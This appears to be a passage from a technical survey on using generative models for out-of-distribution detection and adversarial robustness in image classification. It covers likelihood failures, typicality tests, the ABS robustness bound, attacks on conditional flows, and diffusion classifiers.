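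By this argument, even a perfect model of the training data could rank the two sets wrongly. But if no house number could ever occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, a perfect model would give every house number a likelihood of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that imperfect fit may be part of the problem. Other researchers they cite found that flows and convolutional models mostly learn generic, low-level features of images. A model that has learned how neighbouring pixels usually relate can easily predict the pixels of a smooth image, such as a house number, whatever the image shows.

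### High density and typical samples

A generative model can give an image a high density and still almost never produce one like it. For example, a model might draw each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the origin, where every number is 0. The square of each number averages 1, so a sample's squared distance from the origin is about 3,072 and its distance is about 55. Nearly all samples lie at a distance between 53 and 58. The density at the origin is about e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a typical sample, a difference of about 2,200 bits, but the region around the origin is so small that samples practically never land there. If the origin represents a plain grey picture, that picture has the highest density but looks nothing like a sample.

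Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that house numbers are in a similar position, since the CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like one. They proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, their test computes

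$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. It rejects the batch if the result exceeds a limit set on held-out familiar data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images, all SVHN batches of ten, and about 1% of familiar batches. Larger batches help because averaging shrinks the random variation in likelihood. But a classifier often has to decide about one image at a time, and ten consecutive inputs may not all come from the same unfamiliar source.

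Larger batches don't help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same average likelihood. When Glow was trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value as those of faces, and their average was even closer to the training average than the average for new faces was. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images per batch. In the identity above, a low entropy and a large misfit can add up to about the same total as for familiar data.

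Whether a point counts as typical also depends on which summary of it is used, and the training data does not determine which to use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) return to the Gaussian example and judge points by the average of their coordinates instead of their distance from the origin. Samples have an average near 0, so the origin now looks typical, while a point 55 units away can look very unusual.

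### Correcting the likelihood

Since entropy hides the misfit, another remedy is to cancel it. A likelihood ratio compares the model with a reference model r:

$$\log p_\theta(x)-\log r(x)$$

An image that is easy to predict gets a high likelihood from both models, and the subtraction removes the shared part. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that, on average over a dataset, the entropy cancels exactly, leaving only the difference between how badly the two models fit the data. Researchers have trained the reference model on randomly altered copies of the training data, to capture backgrounds, or on millions of unrelated images. The correction for image complexity instead uses a compression program such as PNG as the reference, with the compressed file's size in place of −log r(x). These methods can judge single images, but they work only if the reference fits unfamiliar images about as well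 as familiar ones, which nobody can check without knowing what the unfamiliar images will be.

The ratio is close to what a detector should compute in principle. By Bayes's rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar depend on p(x|unfamiliar)/p(x), and the likelihood supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the familiar data ranks a random unfamiliar number as less likely than a random familiar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, does so 92% of the time, which is the best possible. It does better because it assigns lower likelihoods to larger numbers, which are more likely to be unfamiliar in this example.

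With no knowledge of the unfamiliar data, one can assume that they are spread evenly over the space. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking by density is then optimal. But whether data are spread evenly depends on how they are represented. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, while its square has a density of 5 at 0.01 and 0.5 at 1. Squaring adds no information, yet some values now look ten times as likely as others. A likelihood ratio doesn't change under such a transformation. *GOOD* (2025) tries to generate the missing unfamiliar data.

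The corrections have not performed well in recent comparisons. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) tested detectors on twelve pairs of datasets, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the familiar data and each of the other three as the unfamiliar data. It scored them by AUROC, the ranking score Perera and colleagues used, on which guessing gives 0.5. The typicality test averaged 0.701. Plain likelihood from a diffusion model averaged 0.584, and correcting it for complexity lowered the average to 0.576.

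Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, gets flows to assign higher likelihoods to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones by adding more noise to an input the less it resembles stored training examples. But the method still works when the flow receives only meaningless noise instead of the input, so detection seems to depend mostly on the comparison with stored examples.

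Likelihoods are also easy to manipulate. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, changed a picture of a frog by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and its negative log-likelihood under Glow (higher means less likely) rose from 1.6 to 150. They also altered a noise image until it scored 4.2. An attacker could use the same technique to get familiar inputs rejected or unfamiliar ones accepted. Adversarial training reduced the effect considerably.

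### How much of this applies to reconstruction distance

Part of the objection doesn't apply to classification by synthesis, because it uses a distance rather than a likelihood. This distance has no entropy term, so a varied class isn't penalised for its variety as long as its generator can produce every member.

The problem with simple images carries over, as with the blurred photographs that Yamaç and colleagues tested. The problem of typicality does too, because the search can find odd images that the generator would almost never produce by chance. Pixel distance, like density, also depends on how the image is represented.

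Diffusion models allow a direct comparison of distance and density. The usual reconstruction test adds noise to an image, has the model remove it and measures the error. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, DDPM-OOD, a detector of this kind, averaged 0.817, compared with 0.584 for diffusion likelihood. This supports the 2017 choice of distance over density, at least on these small images.

But denoising can also fail, by giving unfamiliar inputs a lower error than familiar ones. Suppose the training data consist of the numbers −1 and +1 in equal shares, and the unfamiliar input is 0. Under heavy noise the model can't distinguish the two training numbers, so its best estimate is their average, 0. Familiar inputs then have an error of 1, and the unfamiliar one has an error of 0. Under light noise the model can usually distinguish −1 from +1, so the unfamiliar input has the larger error, as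 it should. Javid and colleagues prove more generally that the gap in average error between unfamiliar and familiar data is the sum of two terms. The first is how much harder the unfamiliar data are to denoise, which can be negative. The second is a mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. If the unfamiliar data are easy enough to denoise, the first term outweighs the second, and the unfamiliar data have the lower average error.

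Searching for the closest generated image avoids this error. If a generator can produce only −1 and +1, the input 0 is at distance 1 from both, whereas their average would match it exactly.

Recent detectors use signs of unfamiliarity that remain useful when the error is misleading. In the example, a small change to the noised input near 0 shifts the model's guess sharply towards −1 or +1, so the model is most sensitive where the unfamiliar point lies. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the resulting uncertainty in the model's output. DUO measures the sensitivity of features inside the network and adds the reconstruction error. On the twelve pairs, EigenScore averaged 0.838 and DUO 0.897. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, while EigenScore took 9.48. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) was designed for speed. It uses a simpler combination of two quantities and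 averaged 0.756 in the same comparison.

DUO's average combines very different scores. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it scored 0.986 on SVHN, the pair on which Glow failed. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it scored only 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on celebrity faces, which is little better than guessing.

### Likelihood of learned features

The strongest competing detectors use the features of a trained classifier. One common method, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. Another measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and a third, ViM, combines features with the classifier's scores. Several groups have asked whether a generative model does better on such features than on pixels.

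In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, so the failure had persisted through seven years of improvements in generative models. When they trained the diffusion model on features from a classifier instead, CIFAR-10 received the higher likelihood. Järve and colleagues ran a similar test. The table gives AUROC for the diffusion likelihood and for the best competing detector that each group tried on the same features.

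| Familiar data | Feature network | Unfamiliar data | Diffusion likelihood | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | similar | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | dissimilar | 0.917 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | similar | 0.522 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | dissimilar | 0.638 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT | average of four sets | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| ImageNet-1K | BiT | average of four sets | 0.828 | 0.909 |

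The likelihood matches the best competitor on features from ViT, a transformer, but falls behind on features from the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and BiT. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for the 200 classes of ImageNet-200, where even a simple Gaussian fitted to the features did better. Ding and colleagues suspect that the cause is the large number of features, 2,048 or more, produced by the convolutional networks they used. Neither suggestion explains both results, because ImageNet-1K has five times as many classes as ImageNet-200, and ResNet-18 produces only 512 features, fewer than ViT's 768.

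The choice of features matters more than the choice of detector. Ding and colleagues' method averaged 0.638 with features from the self-supervised network MAE and 0.932 with features from DINOv2, another self-supervised network. On microscope images, where tumours were the unfamiliar data, it scored 0.894 with a network trained on pathology slides and 0.613 with one trained on everyday photographs.

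Even the best method in the table, the likelihood on ViT features, let through 17% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. That figure is an average across image sets, including 2% for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, and 33% for ImageNet-O, the set most similar to the training data.

It's also unclear whether a more accurate density model is a better detector. Ding and colleagues found that it was on DINOv2 features, but Li and colleagues found that detection with Gaussian models of ResNet-50 features improved steadily as they made the fit worse. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. A developer therefore can't choose a detector by how well it models the familiar data, which may be the only data available.

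Features can also leave out information a detector needs. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it images of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537. The same overlap would have affected a diffusion model trained on those features.

One approach combines several networks. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) fitted diffusion models to the features of three networks, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The figures are AUROC for the better of two versions of each.

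| Feature network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Bhuyan converts each likelihood into the share of familiar images that score as low or lower, and uses the smallest share to judge the input. The combination reached at least 0.94 on all three sets and on a fourth set, which contains textures. Each network then needs a stricter threshold, because every extra test can raise a false alarm. Three independent tests, each with a 2% false alarm rate, would together reject almost 6% of familiar images.

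The corrupted pictures in the last column still show the ten CIFAR-10 classes. DINOv2 scores poorly on them because it was trained to ignore such damage, which is useful in a classifier. A detector that flags them will make the classifier abstain on blurred or noisy photographs that it might have labelled correctly.

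## Resisting small adversarial changes by modelling each class

A detector that rejects an adversarially altered image of a 3 prevents an error, but it also lets an attacker stop the classifier from answering. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tried to build a classifier that would still label the image as a 3. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained one generator per class and used the generators to choose the label.

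### How the model scores an image

Schott and colleagues called their model analysis by synthesis (ABS). It consists of ten VAEs, each trained on one digit. The decoder for class y, written G_y, turns a latent vector z of eight numbers into an image. The score for class y is the best ELBO that any latent vector achieves, which comes to

$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{\lVert x-G_y(z)\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert z\rVert_2^2}{2}\right]+\text{constant}$$

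The first term is the squared pixel distance between the input and the generated image, scaled by σ, the amount of pixel noise assumed in the VAE. The second term, absent from plain distance, penalizes latent vectors far from the origin, which the VAE would rarely draw. A generator can still have the best score with such a vector if its image is close enough to the input.

Schott and colleagues used the VAEs' encoders only in training, because an encoder is a neural network that small changes to the input can mislead. To classify an image, ABS tries 8,000 random latent vectors for each class, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. For ten classes, this takes 80,000 comparisons and 500 gradient steps per image.

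ABS then converts the scores into probabilities with a modified softmax:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\right)}$$

The constant α sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the scores, and η flattens them when every class fits badly. Schott and colleagues set η to 0.000039. If the exponential for class 3 is 0.01 and the other nine are practically zero, class 3 gets a probability of 0.97. If its exponential is only 0.000001, its probability is 0.10, the same as a random guess among ten classes. An ordinary softmax would give nearly 1 in both cases.

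This correction works only if the scores drop as inputs move away from the data. Schott and colleagues also tried it on an ordinary convolutional network and saw no improvement on unrecognizable images, which fits the proof by Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks far from their training data. Schott and colleagues also changed random noise until a model assigned at least 90% confidence to a chosen digit. The ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues both gave high confidence to unrecognizable images, but ABS did not.

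### Why a small change has a limited effect

An ordinary network passes the input through many layers, each of which can magnify a small change. The score in ABS depends on the input only through its distance to generated images, and moving an image by ε can't change any of those distances by more than ε. This gives a radius within which no attack can change the label.

Suppose ABS correctly labels x as class y, using the latent vector z*. Let r be the distance from x to the image G_y(z*), and d the distance from x to the closest image any other class's decoder can produce. An attacker moves x by an L2 distance of ε.

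1. The image G_y(z*) is now at most r + ε away. The search may find something better, so the score for class y is at least −(r + ε)²/2σ² − ‖z*‖²/2, leaving out the constant.
2. Every image from the other decoders is still at least d − ε away. The penalty on their latent vectors is at least zero, so no other class can score above −(d − ε)²/2σ².
3. The label can't change as long as the first number is larger than the second. After multiplying out, the ε² terms cancel and leave

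$$\varepsilon<\frac{d-r}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2}{2(d+r)}$$

If the correct decoder comes within 2 of the image and no other decoder comes within 4, the radius is 1, minus the small correction for z*. An image gets a large radius when its own class reproduces it much better than any other class can. (The formula that Schott and colleagues print for the radius is different and doesn't follow from their two bounds. The one above does.)

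The reported guaranteed radius averages 0.690 over the MNIST test set. A change of that size could take one pixel 69% of the way from black to white. An earlier method with a guarantee averaged 0.48. For L∞ changes there is no simple formula, but a similar calculation gave a median of 0.06.

The guarantee assumes that the search finds the true minimum d. A search that misses the closest image from another class overestimates d and therefore the radius. Schott and colleagues argue that this error is small because the latent space is smooth and has only eight dimensions. Ten runs with different random seeds gave almost the same average, with an error of 0.005. This is reassuring but not proof, since every run could miss the same image. Step 1 also assumes that the search on the altered image does at least as well as z*, which a real search with 50 gradient steps might not do.

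### Results under different limits

Schott and colleagues attacked ABS and five other classifiers with many methods, and counted a classifier as fooled on an image if any method succeeded. One of the five, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white. The table shows accuracy on unaltered digits and under attack.

| Model | Unaltered | L2 limit 1.5 | L∞ limit 0.3 | L0 limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
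| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |

ABS did far better than the others under the L2 limit but almost as badly as the ordinary network under the L∞ limit. The L∞ limit allows much larger changes, as measured by L2 distance. Changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4, which is more than five times the L2 limit in the table and twelve times the average guaranteed radius. The nearest-neighbour classifier also beat the adversarially trained network under the L2 limit, which suggests that comparing L2 distances accounts for some of the resistance to L2 attacks.

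Rounding accounts for much of the L∞ result. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 rarely takes them past the halfway point, and rounding removes it. Even the ordinary network kept 64% accuracy with rounding, and modelling each class added only 13 points. Under an L2 limit, rounding helps the attacker, who can move a black pixel halfway and have the model treat it as white. A limit of 1.5 allows nine such flips but only two full changes from black to white. The benefit of rounding also depends on MNIST, because photographs have few pixels that are purely black or white.

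The ranking also depends on the chosen limit. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for an L∞ limit of 0.3, and it leads at that limit, but Binary ABS would have led by a wide margin at 0.35. The median size of the smallest successful change, which doesn't depend on a chosen limit, was 0.44 for Binary ABS and 0.34 for Mądry and colleagues' network.

The results also depend on the attacks. The adversarially trained network kept at least 88% accuracy under the L2 attacks that use gradients, but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's final label. ABS is harder to test because its search gives attackers no direct gradient. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack that moves the input towards the image generated by the best-scoring wrong class. That attack left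 ABS with 85% accuracy, and the full set of attacks combined reduced it further.

The median L2 change needed to change the predicted label was 2.3 for ABS and 1.1 for the ordinary network. With changes of about 2.3, many of the altered digits look like something between the original digit and the new label. If people would also find these digits ambiguous, the new label isn't clearly a mistake. The evidence that the digits look ambiguous is a set of example pictures, not a test with human viewers.

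ABS did not work well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly. Schott and colleagues also noted that using one VAE per class scales badly with the number of classes, and suggested using faster and better generative models, such as flows.

### How little a label adds to an image's likelihood

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used a flow and assigned each class its own region of the latent space. The flow was a version of Glow, the model that gave house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training photographs.

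When they trained it on likelihood alone, the model reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. The likelihood of an image and its label splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

For a model that ignores the label and gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C, the second part of the loss is log C, or 3.3 bits with ten classes. The first part is about 10,700 bits for a CIFAR-10 image at 3.47 bits per dimension. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by slightly improving how the model predicts background texture than by learning what the picture shows. A confident wrong label also adds much more than 3.3 bits, so when the class is uncertain, the model has a lower expected loss if it spreads probability across the classes.

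Fetaya and colleagues gave the label more weight in training, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2%. A second version, which keeps the class information in a separate part of the latent vector, reached 84.0%. Both gave slightly worse likelihoods than the original. Similarly, the accuracy of PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, rose from 25% to 86%, while its likelihood worsened from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

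Even an accurate generative classifier may not notice that an image and a label don't belong together. To give the correct class a probability of at least 1 − δ, its log-likelihood only has to exceed every other class's by

$$\log C+\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, this lead is 13.8 in natural logarithms. Fetaya and colleagues give it as "about 6", which is the value in base-10 logarithms. Log-likelihoods vary by much more than that between images, so a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" can have an ordinary likelihood even when the model gives "cat" almost all the probability. When Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of test images with the correct label and with the most likely wrong one, the likelihoods for the wrong labels did not stand out.

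### Blended images and real ones

They then tested whether the model could reject adversarial examples by their low likelihood. Their threshold accepted every MNIST test image but only 78.6% of CIFAR-10 test images. Changes to an image were limited to an L2 distance of 1.5 for MNIST and 33/255 for CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image with the wrong label and moves it towards the image under attack while keeping the label wrong. One version of each attack ignored the threshold, and another tried to keep the likelihood high enough to be accepted. The table shows how often each made the first reweighted model misclassify an image without rejecting it.

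| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, staying within it | 17% | 6% |
| Boundary, ignoring the threshold | 43% | 67% |
| Boundary, staying within it | 0% | 100% |

The defence failed completely on CIFAR-10, though it would have looked strong if judged only by the Carlini–Wagner results. The MNIST result is better, but the zero in the last row is misleading because an attacker could use the version of the attack that ignores the threshold, which succeeded 43% of the time.

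Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the result in the last row depends on whether the model accepts the images that lie between two real ones. The Boundary Attack constrained by the threshold starts from a real image of another class and has to reach its target without passing through images that the model rejects. To test their suspicion, the researchers blended pairs of images from different classes, from 100% of one to 100% of the other. For MNIST, likelihood fell steeply between the two images, and the model accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. For CIFAR-10, the model accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, although the same threshold rejected more than a fifth of real test photographs. The CIFAR-10 blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real photographs at either end.

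Variance probably explains part of this. An even blend of two unrelated photographs has half the pixel variance of either, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow assigns higher likelihoods to images with less variance. Blending two digits has a different effect because it produces grey strokes, which are rare in MNIST.

The failure on CIFAR-10 came from the amount of image detail unrelated to class, which is high in almost any photograph, and not from the classes being harder to tell apart. Fetaya and colleagues tested this by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits remained easy to recognize, and the model classified 98% of them correctly. But the images now took 4.58 bits per dimension to describe, compared with 1.10 for plain MNIST, and blends again had likelihoods as high as real images.

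### A nearly correct model that an attacker can fool

These experiments tested particular models, and a better one might have resisted the attacks. Fetaya and colleagues also proved that fitting the data well doesn't guarantee resistance, even for an almost perfect model. They did this by constructing two classes of points in a high-dimensional space.

Suppose there are two equally common classes of points in 100 dimensions. Class 0 has 10% of its points within distance 1 of the origin and the rest at distances between 1 and 1.1. Class 1 has 1% of its points within distance 1 and the rest at distances between 2 and 3. Within each of these regions, the points are spread evenly. The model is exactly right about class 1, but it simplifies class 0 by spreading the points evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1.

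| Region | Class 0, true share | Class 0, model's share | Class 1, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ball (0 to 1) | 10% | 0.007% | 1% |
| Thin shell (1 to 1.1) | 90% | 99.993% | 0% |
| Distant shell (2 to 3) | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The model assigns the inner ball such a small share because volume grows with the hundredth power of the radius, so the inner ball fills only 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00007, of the larger one. By Bayes's rule, a point in the inner ball truly belongs to class 0 with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%. The model calculates this probability as 0.00007/(0.00007 + 0.01), or about 0.7%, and confidently labels the point class 1.

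The model rarely makes this mistake on ordinary data, because only about 5% of all points are class-0 points in the inner ball. Another 45% are class-0 points in the thin shell, where the model is always right, but each is within 0.1 of the inner ball, so an attacker can push it inside. The model then switches to class 1, although the correct label is still most likely class 0. A likelihood threshold doesn't prevent this, because the model's density is about 139 times higher in the inner ball than in the thin shell.

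This model is close to the true distribution by the usual measure, with an average log-likelihood on real data only 0.31 below the best possible, in natural logarithms. More dimensions make the gap smaller. With 1,000 dimensions and inner-ball shares of 0.1% and 0.01%, it falls to about 0.04, and the attacker can now fool the model on almost half of all inputs. Fetaya and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the model and the true distribution can be arbitrarily close to zero in both directions while the attack still works on more than a third of inputs.

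The theorem rules out any general argument that a generative classifier must be safe because it fits the data well. It doesn't show that digits or photographs are arranged like these balls and shells, and it doesn't rule out a guarantee that uses more than the quality of the fit. The ABS bound, for example, uses the distances around each image. In the theorem's example, a decoder for class 1 could produce points within 0.1 of any point in the thin shell, so the bound would correctly guarantee a radius of at most 0.05 there. Fetaya and colleagues cite ABS as evidence that generative classifiers can be very robust in practice.

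### Attempts to scale up

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, looked for a method that needs less computation than the long search in ABS. They kept the VAE's encoder and estimated each class's likelihood from ten latent vectors. Their most robust version on MNIST kept 31% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3, but only 5% under PGD with momentum. On CIFAR-10 pictures of two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, it kept 66% and 38% under the same two attacks with a limit of 0.1. With all ten classes, the two versions for which they report accuracy classified fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

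To raise accuracy, Li and colleagues applied their models to features from VGG16, an ordinary image classifier. The combination reached about 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and resisted their attacks much better than VGG16 alone. But the input again passed through an ordinary network before reaching the generative model, and that network can magnify small changes before any distance is measured. When Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the classifier with adaptive attacks, its accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They left open whether similar attacks would work on ABS.

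Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained a flow on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Because the label contributes little to the training loss, they multiplied its part by a number β. With β = 1, the flow classified 67.3% of test images correctly and needed 4.34 bits per dimension. Training only for classification raised accuracy to 76.3%, close to the 77.4% of ResNet-50, a standard network of similar design. But this version needed 47 bits per dimension, so it hardly modelled images. The flow also needed about twice as much computation as ResNet-50.

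An attacker had to change an image about twice as much to fool the flow as to fool ResNet-50, but Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that the flow does not fully prevent attacks. It was no more accurate than ResNet-50 on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs. Its confidence was somewhat more reliable, which matters for selective classification. Among answers with at least 99.7% confidence, the flow with β = 1 was wrong about 3.9 times as often as its confidence implied, compared with about 6.8 times for ResNet-50.

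A Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, attributes the difficulty with complex images to two weaknesses also found in classification by synthesis. Generators can reproduce unfamiliar images, and the measures of similarity are poor. By addressing the first weakness and making other changes, the thesis extended robust generative classification from digits to structured colour images. It also proposes a new similarity measure for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that significantly improved results.

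*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) combined class models with adversarial training. For each CIFAR-10 class, a separate network learns to tell that class's images from adversarially altered images of the other nine. Yin treats each network's output as an unnormalized log-density and picks the class with the highest output. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, this classifier had a robust accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 70.2% for an adversarially trained softmax network, and its lead grew with larger changes. It was less accurate on unaltered images, at 88.1% against 90.8%. Each classifier's robust accuracy was measured with one type of attack, so a lead of two points is weak evidence that one is safer. Both classifiers also rely on adversarial training, which may explain most of their resistance. Yin's method needs a network for every class, while the ImageNet flow and later classifiers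 built on a single diffusion model do not.

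## Using diffusion models as classifiers

A single diffusion model can cover every class if it receives the class label as an extra input. In training, it gets a noised image with its label and learns to predict the noise. The correct label makes this easier, since a network given the label "cat" can better distinguish fur from noise. To classify an unlabelled image, a diffusion classifier adds noise to it, predicts that noise using each label in turn, and chooses the label that gives the best prediction.

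### From predicted noise to a label

For an image x and K possible labels, the program does the following:

1. It draws random noise ε and mixes it with the image at noise level t, giving x_t = √α_t·x + σ_t·ε. Higher levels contain more noise and less image.
2. It runs the network on x_t once for each label y. The output ε_θ(x_t, t, y) is a prediction of the noise.
3. It computes the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖², which it can do because it added the noise itself.
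4. It repeats this at many noise levels and takes a weighted average of the errors for each label.
5. It chooses the label with the lowest average.

The ELBO connects these errors to the likelihood. A diffusion model generates an image in T small steps, and the ELBO compares each step with the ideal step for someone who already knew the finished image. Both steps are Gaussian with the same spread, so they differ only in their means, and the distance between the means is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Adding up the steps gives

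$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\;-\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\rVert_2^2+C$$

where the weights w_t follow from the noise schedule and C is a small constant. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, put this bound into Bayes's rule in place of log p(x|y). If all labels are equally common, p(y) cancels. Writing e_y for the average weighted error under label y, they get

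$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-e_y}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j}}$$

The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood also cancels if it is the same for every label, but otherwise it can change the classification.

The table works through an example with three labels, three noise levels and invented errors that already include the weights.

| Noise level | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
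| Medium | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Heavy | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Probability | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

"Dog" has the lowest error under heavy noise, but "cat" has the lowest average error. The probabilities are less meaningful than the ranking. The ELBO is a sum over noise levels, and summing the errors here instead of averaging them would give probabilities of 0.63, 0.34 and 0.03. With a thousand noise levels, the difference between summing and averaging would be much larger. Averaging leaves the label unchanged but makes the classifier look much less certain than Bayes's rule would.

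These probabilities, like those from a softmax, can't show that an image belongs to none of the classes. The model's overall error might show this, but it has the same weaknesses as other likelihoods. Chen and colleagues found that the error could separate ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from blurred or noisy copies, but not reliably from copies with added fog or frost.

### Why a good generator isn't enough

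Chen and colleagues first studied a perfect diffusion model by deriving the network with the lowest possible error on a fixed set of images, then the classifier it produces. For each class, this classifier averages the differences between the input and the stored images, giving most weight to the closest ones, and chooses the class with the smallest result. This makes it close to a nearest-neighbour classifier. AutoAttack did not fool it on any image at an L∞ limit of 8/255 or an L2 limit of 0.5.

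That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the stored set included the test images, whereas a real model has to label images it has never seen. An L∞ change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so the altered image stays close to its original, which the classifier has stored under the correct label.

The trained diffusion model classified 93.55% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 35.94% under the L∞ attack. On attacked pictures, its errors were much larger than those of the perfect model. It did far better than earlier generative classifiers in the same test. JEM, which treats an ordinary classifier's scores as densities, classified 8.20% correctly under attack. A classifier that used a diffusion-type model to compute the likelihood by integration, instead of averaging errors over noise, classified 0% correctly under attack, even though it was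 more accurate on unaltered pictures (95.04%).

An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests where the resistance comes from. To save time, they changed the last layer of the network so that it would predict the noise for all ten labels at once. Trained in the usual way, this network gave almost the same prediction for every label and was only 60% accurate. They then trained it with the ordinary classification loss. This raised test accuracy to 82.48%, but robust accuracy was zero and the images the network generated looked like noise. The procedure for choosing a label hadn't changed, so that procedure alone doesn't protect a classifier. Chen and colleagues suspect that learning to remove noise forces a network to learn robust features, though they say they don't fully understand the effect. They eventually trained the new network to copy the predictions of a standard diffusion model.

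### Moving the input before classifying it

To raise robust accuracy, Chen and colleagues added a step before classification and called the result the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). The step changes the image to reduce the model's error in predicting noise without a label, which raises the lower bound on log p(x). Raising p(x|y) for the correct y would be better, but the correct y is unknown before classification. RDC takes five gradient steps, each with one random noise level and one draw of noise, and keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its starting value. A smaller limit fails to undo the attack on some images, and a larger one can move an image into another class.

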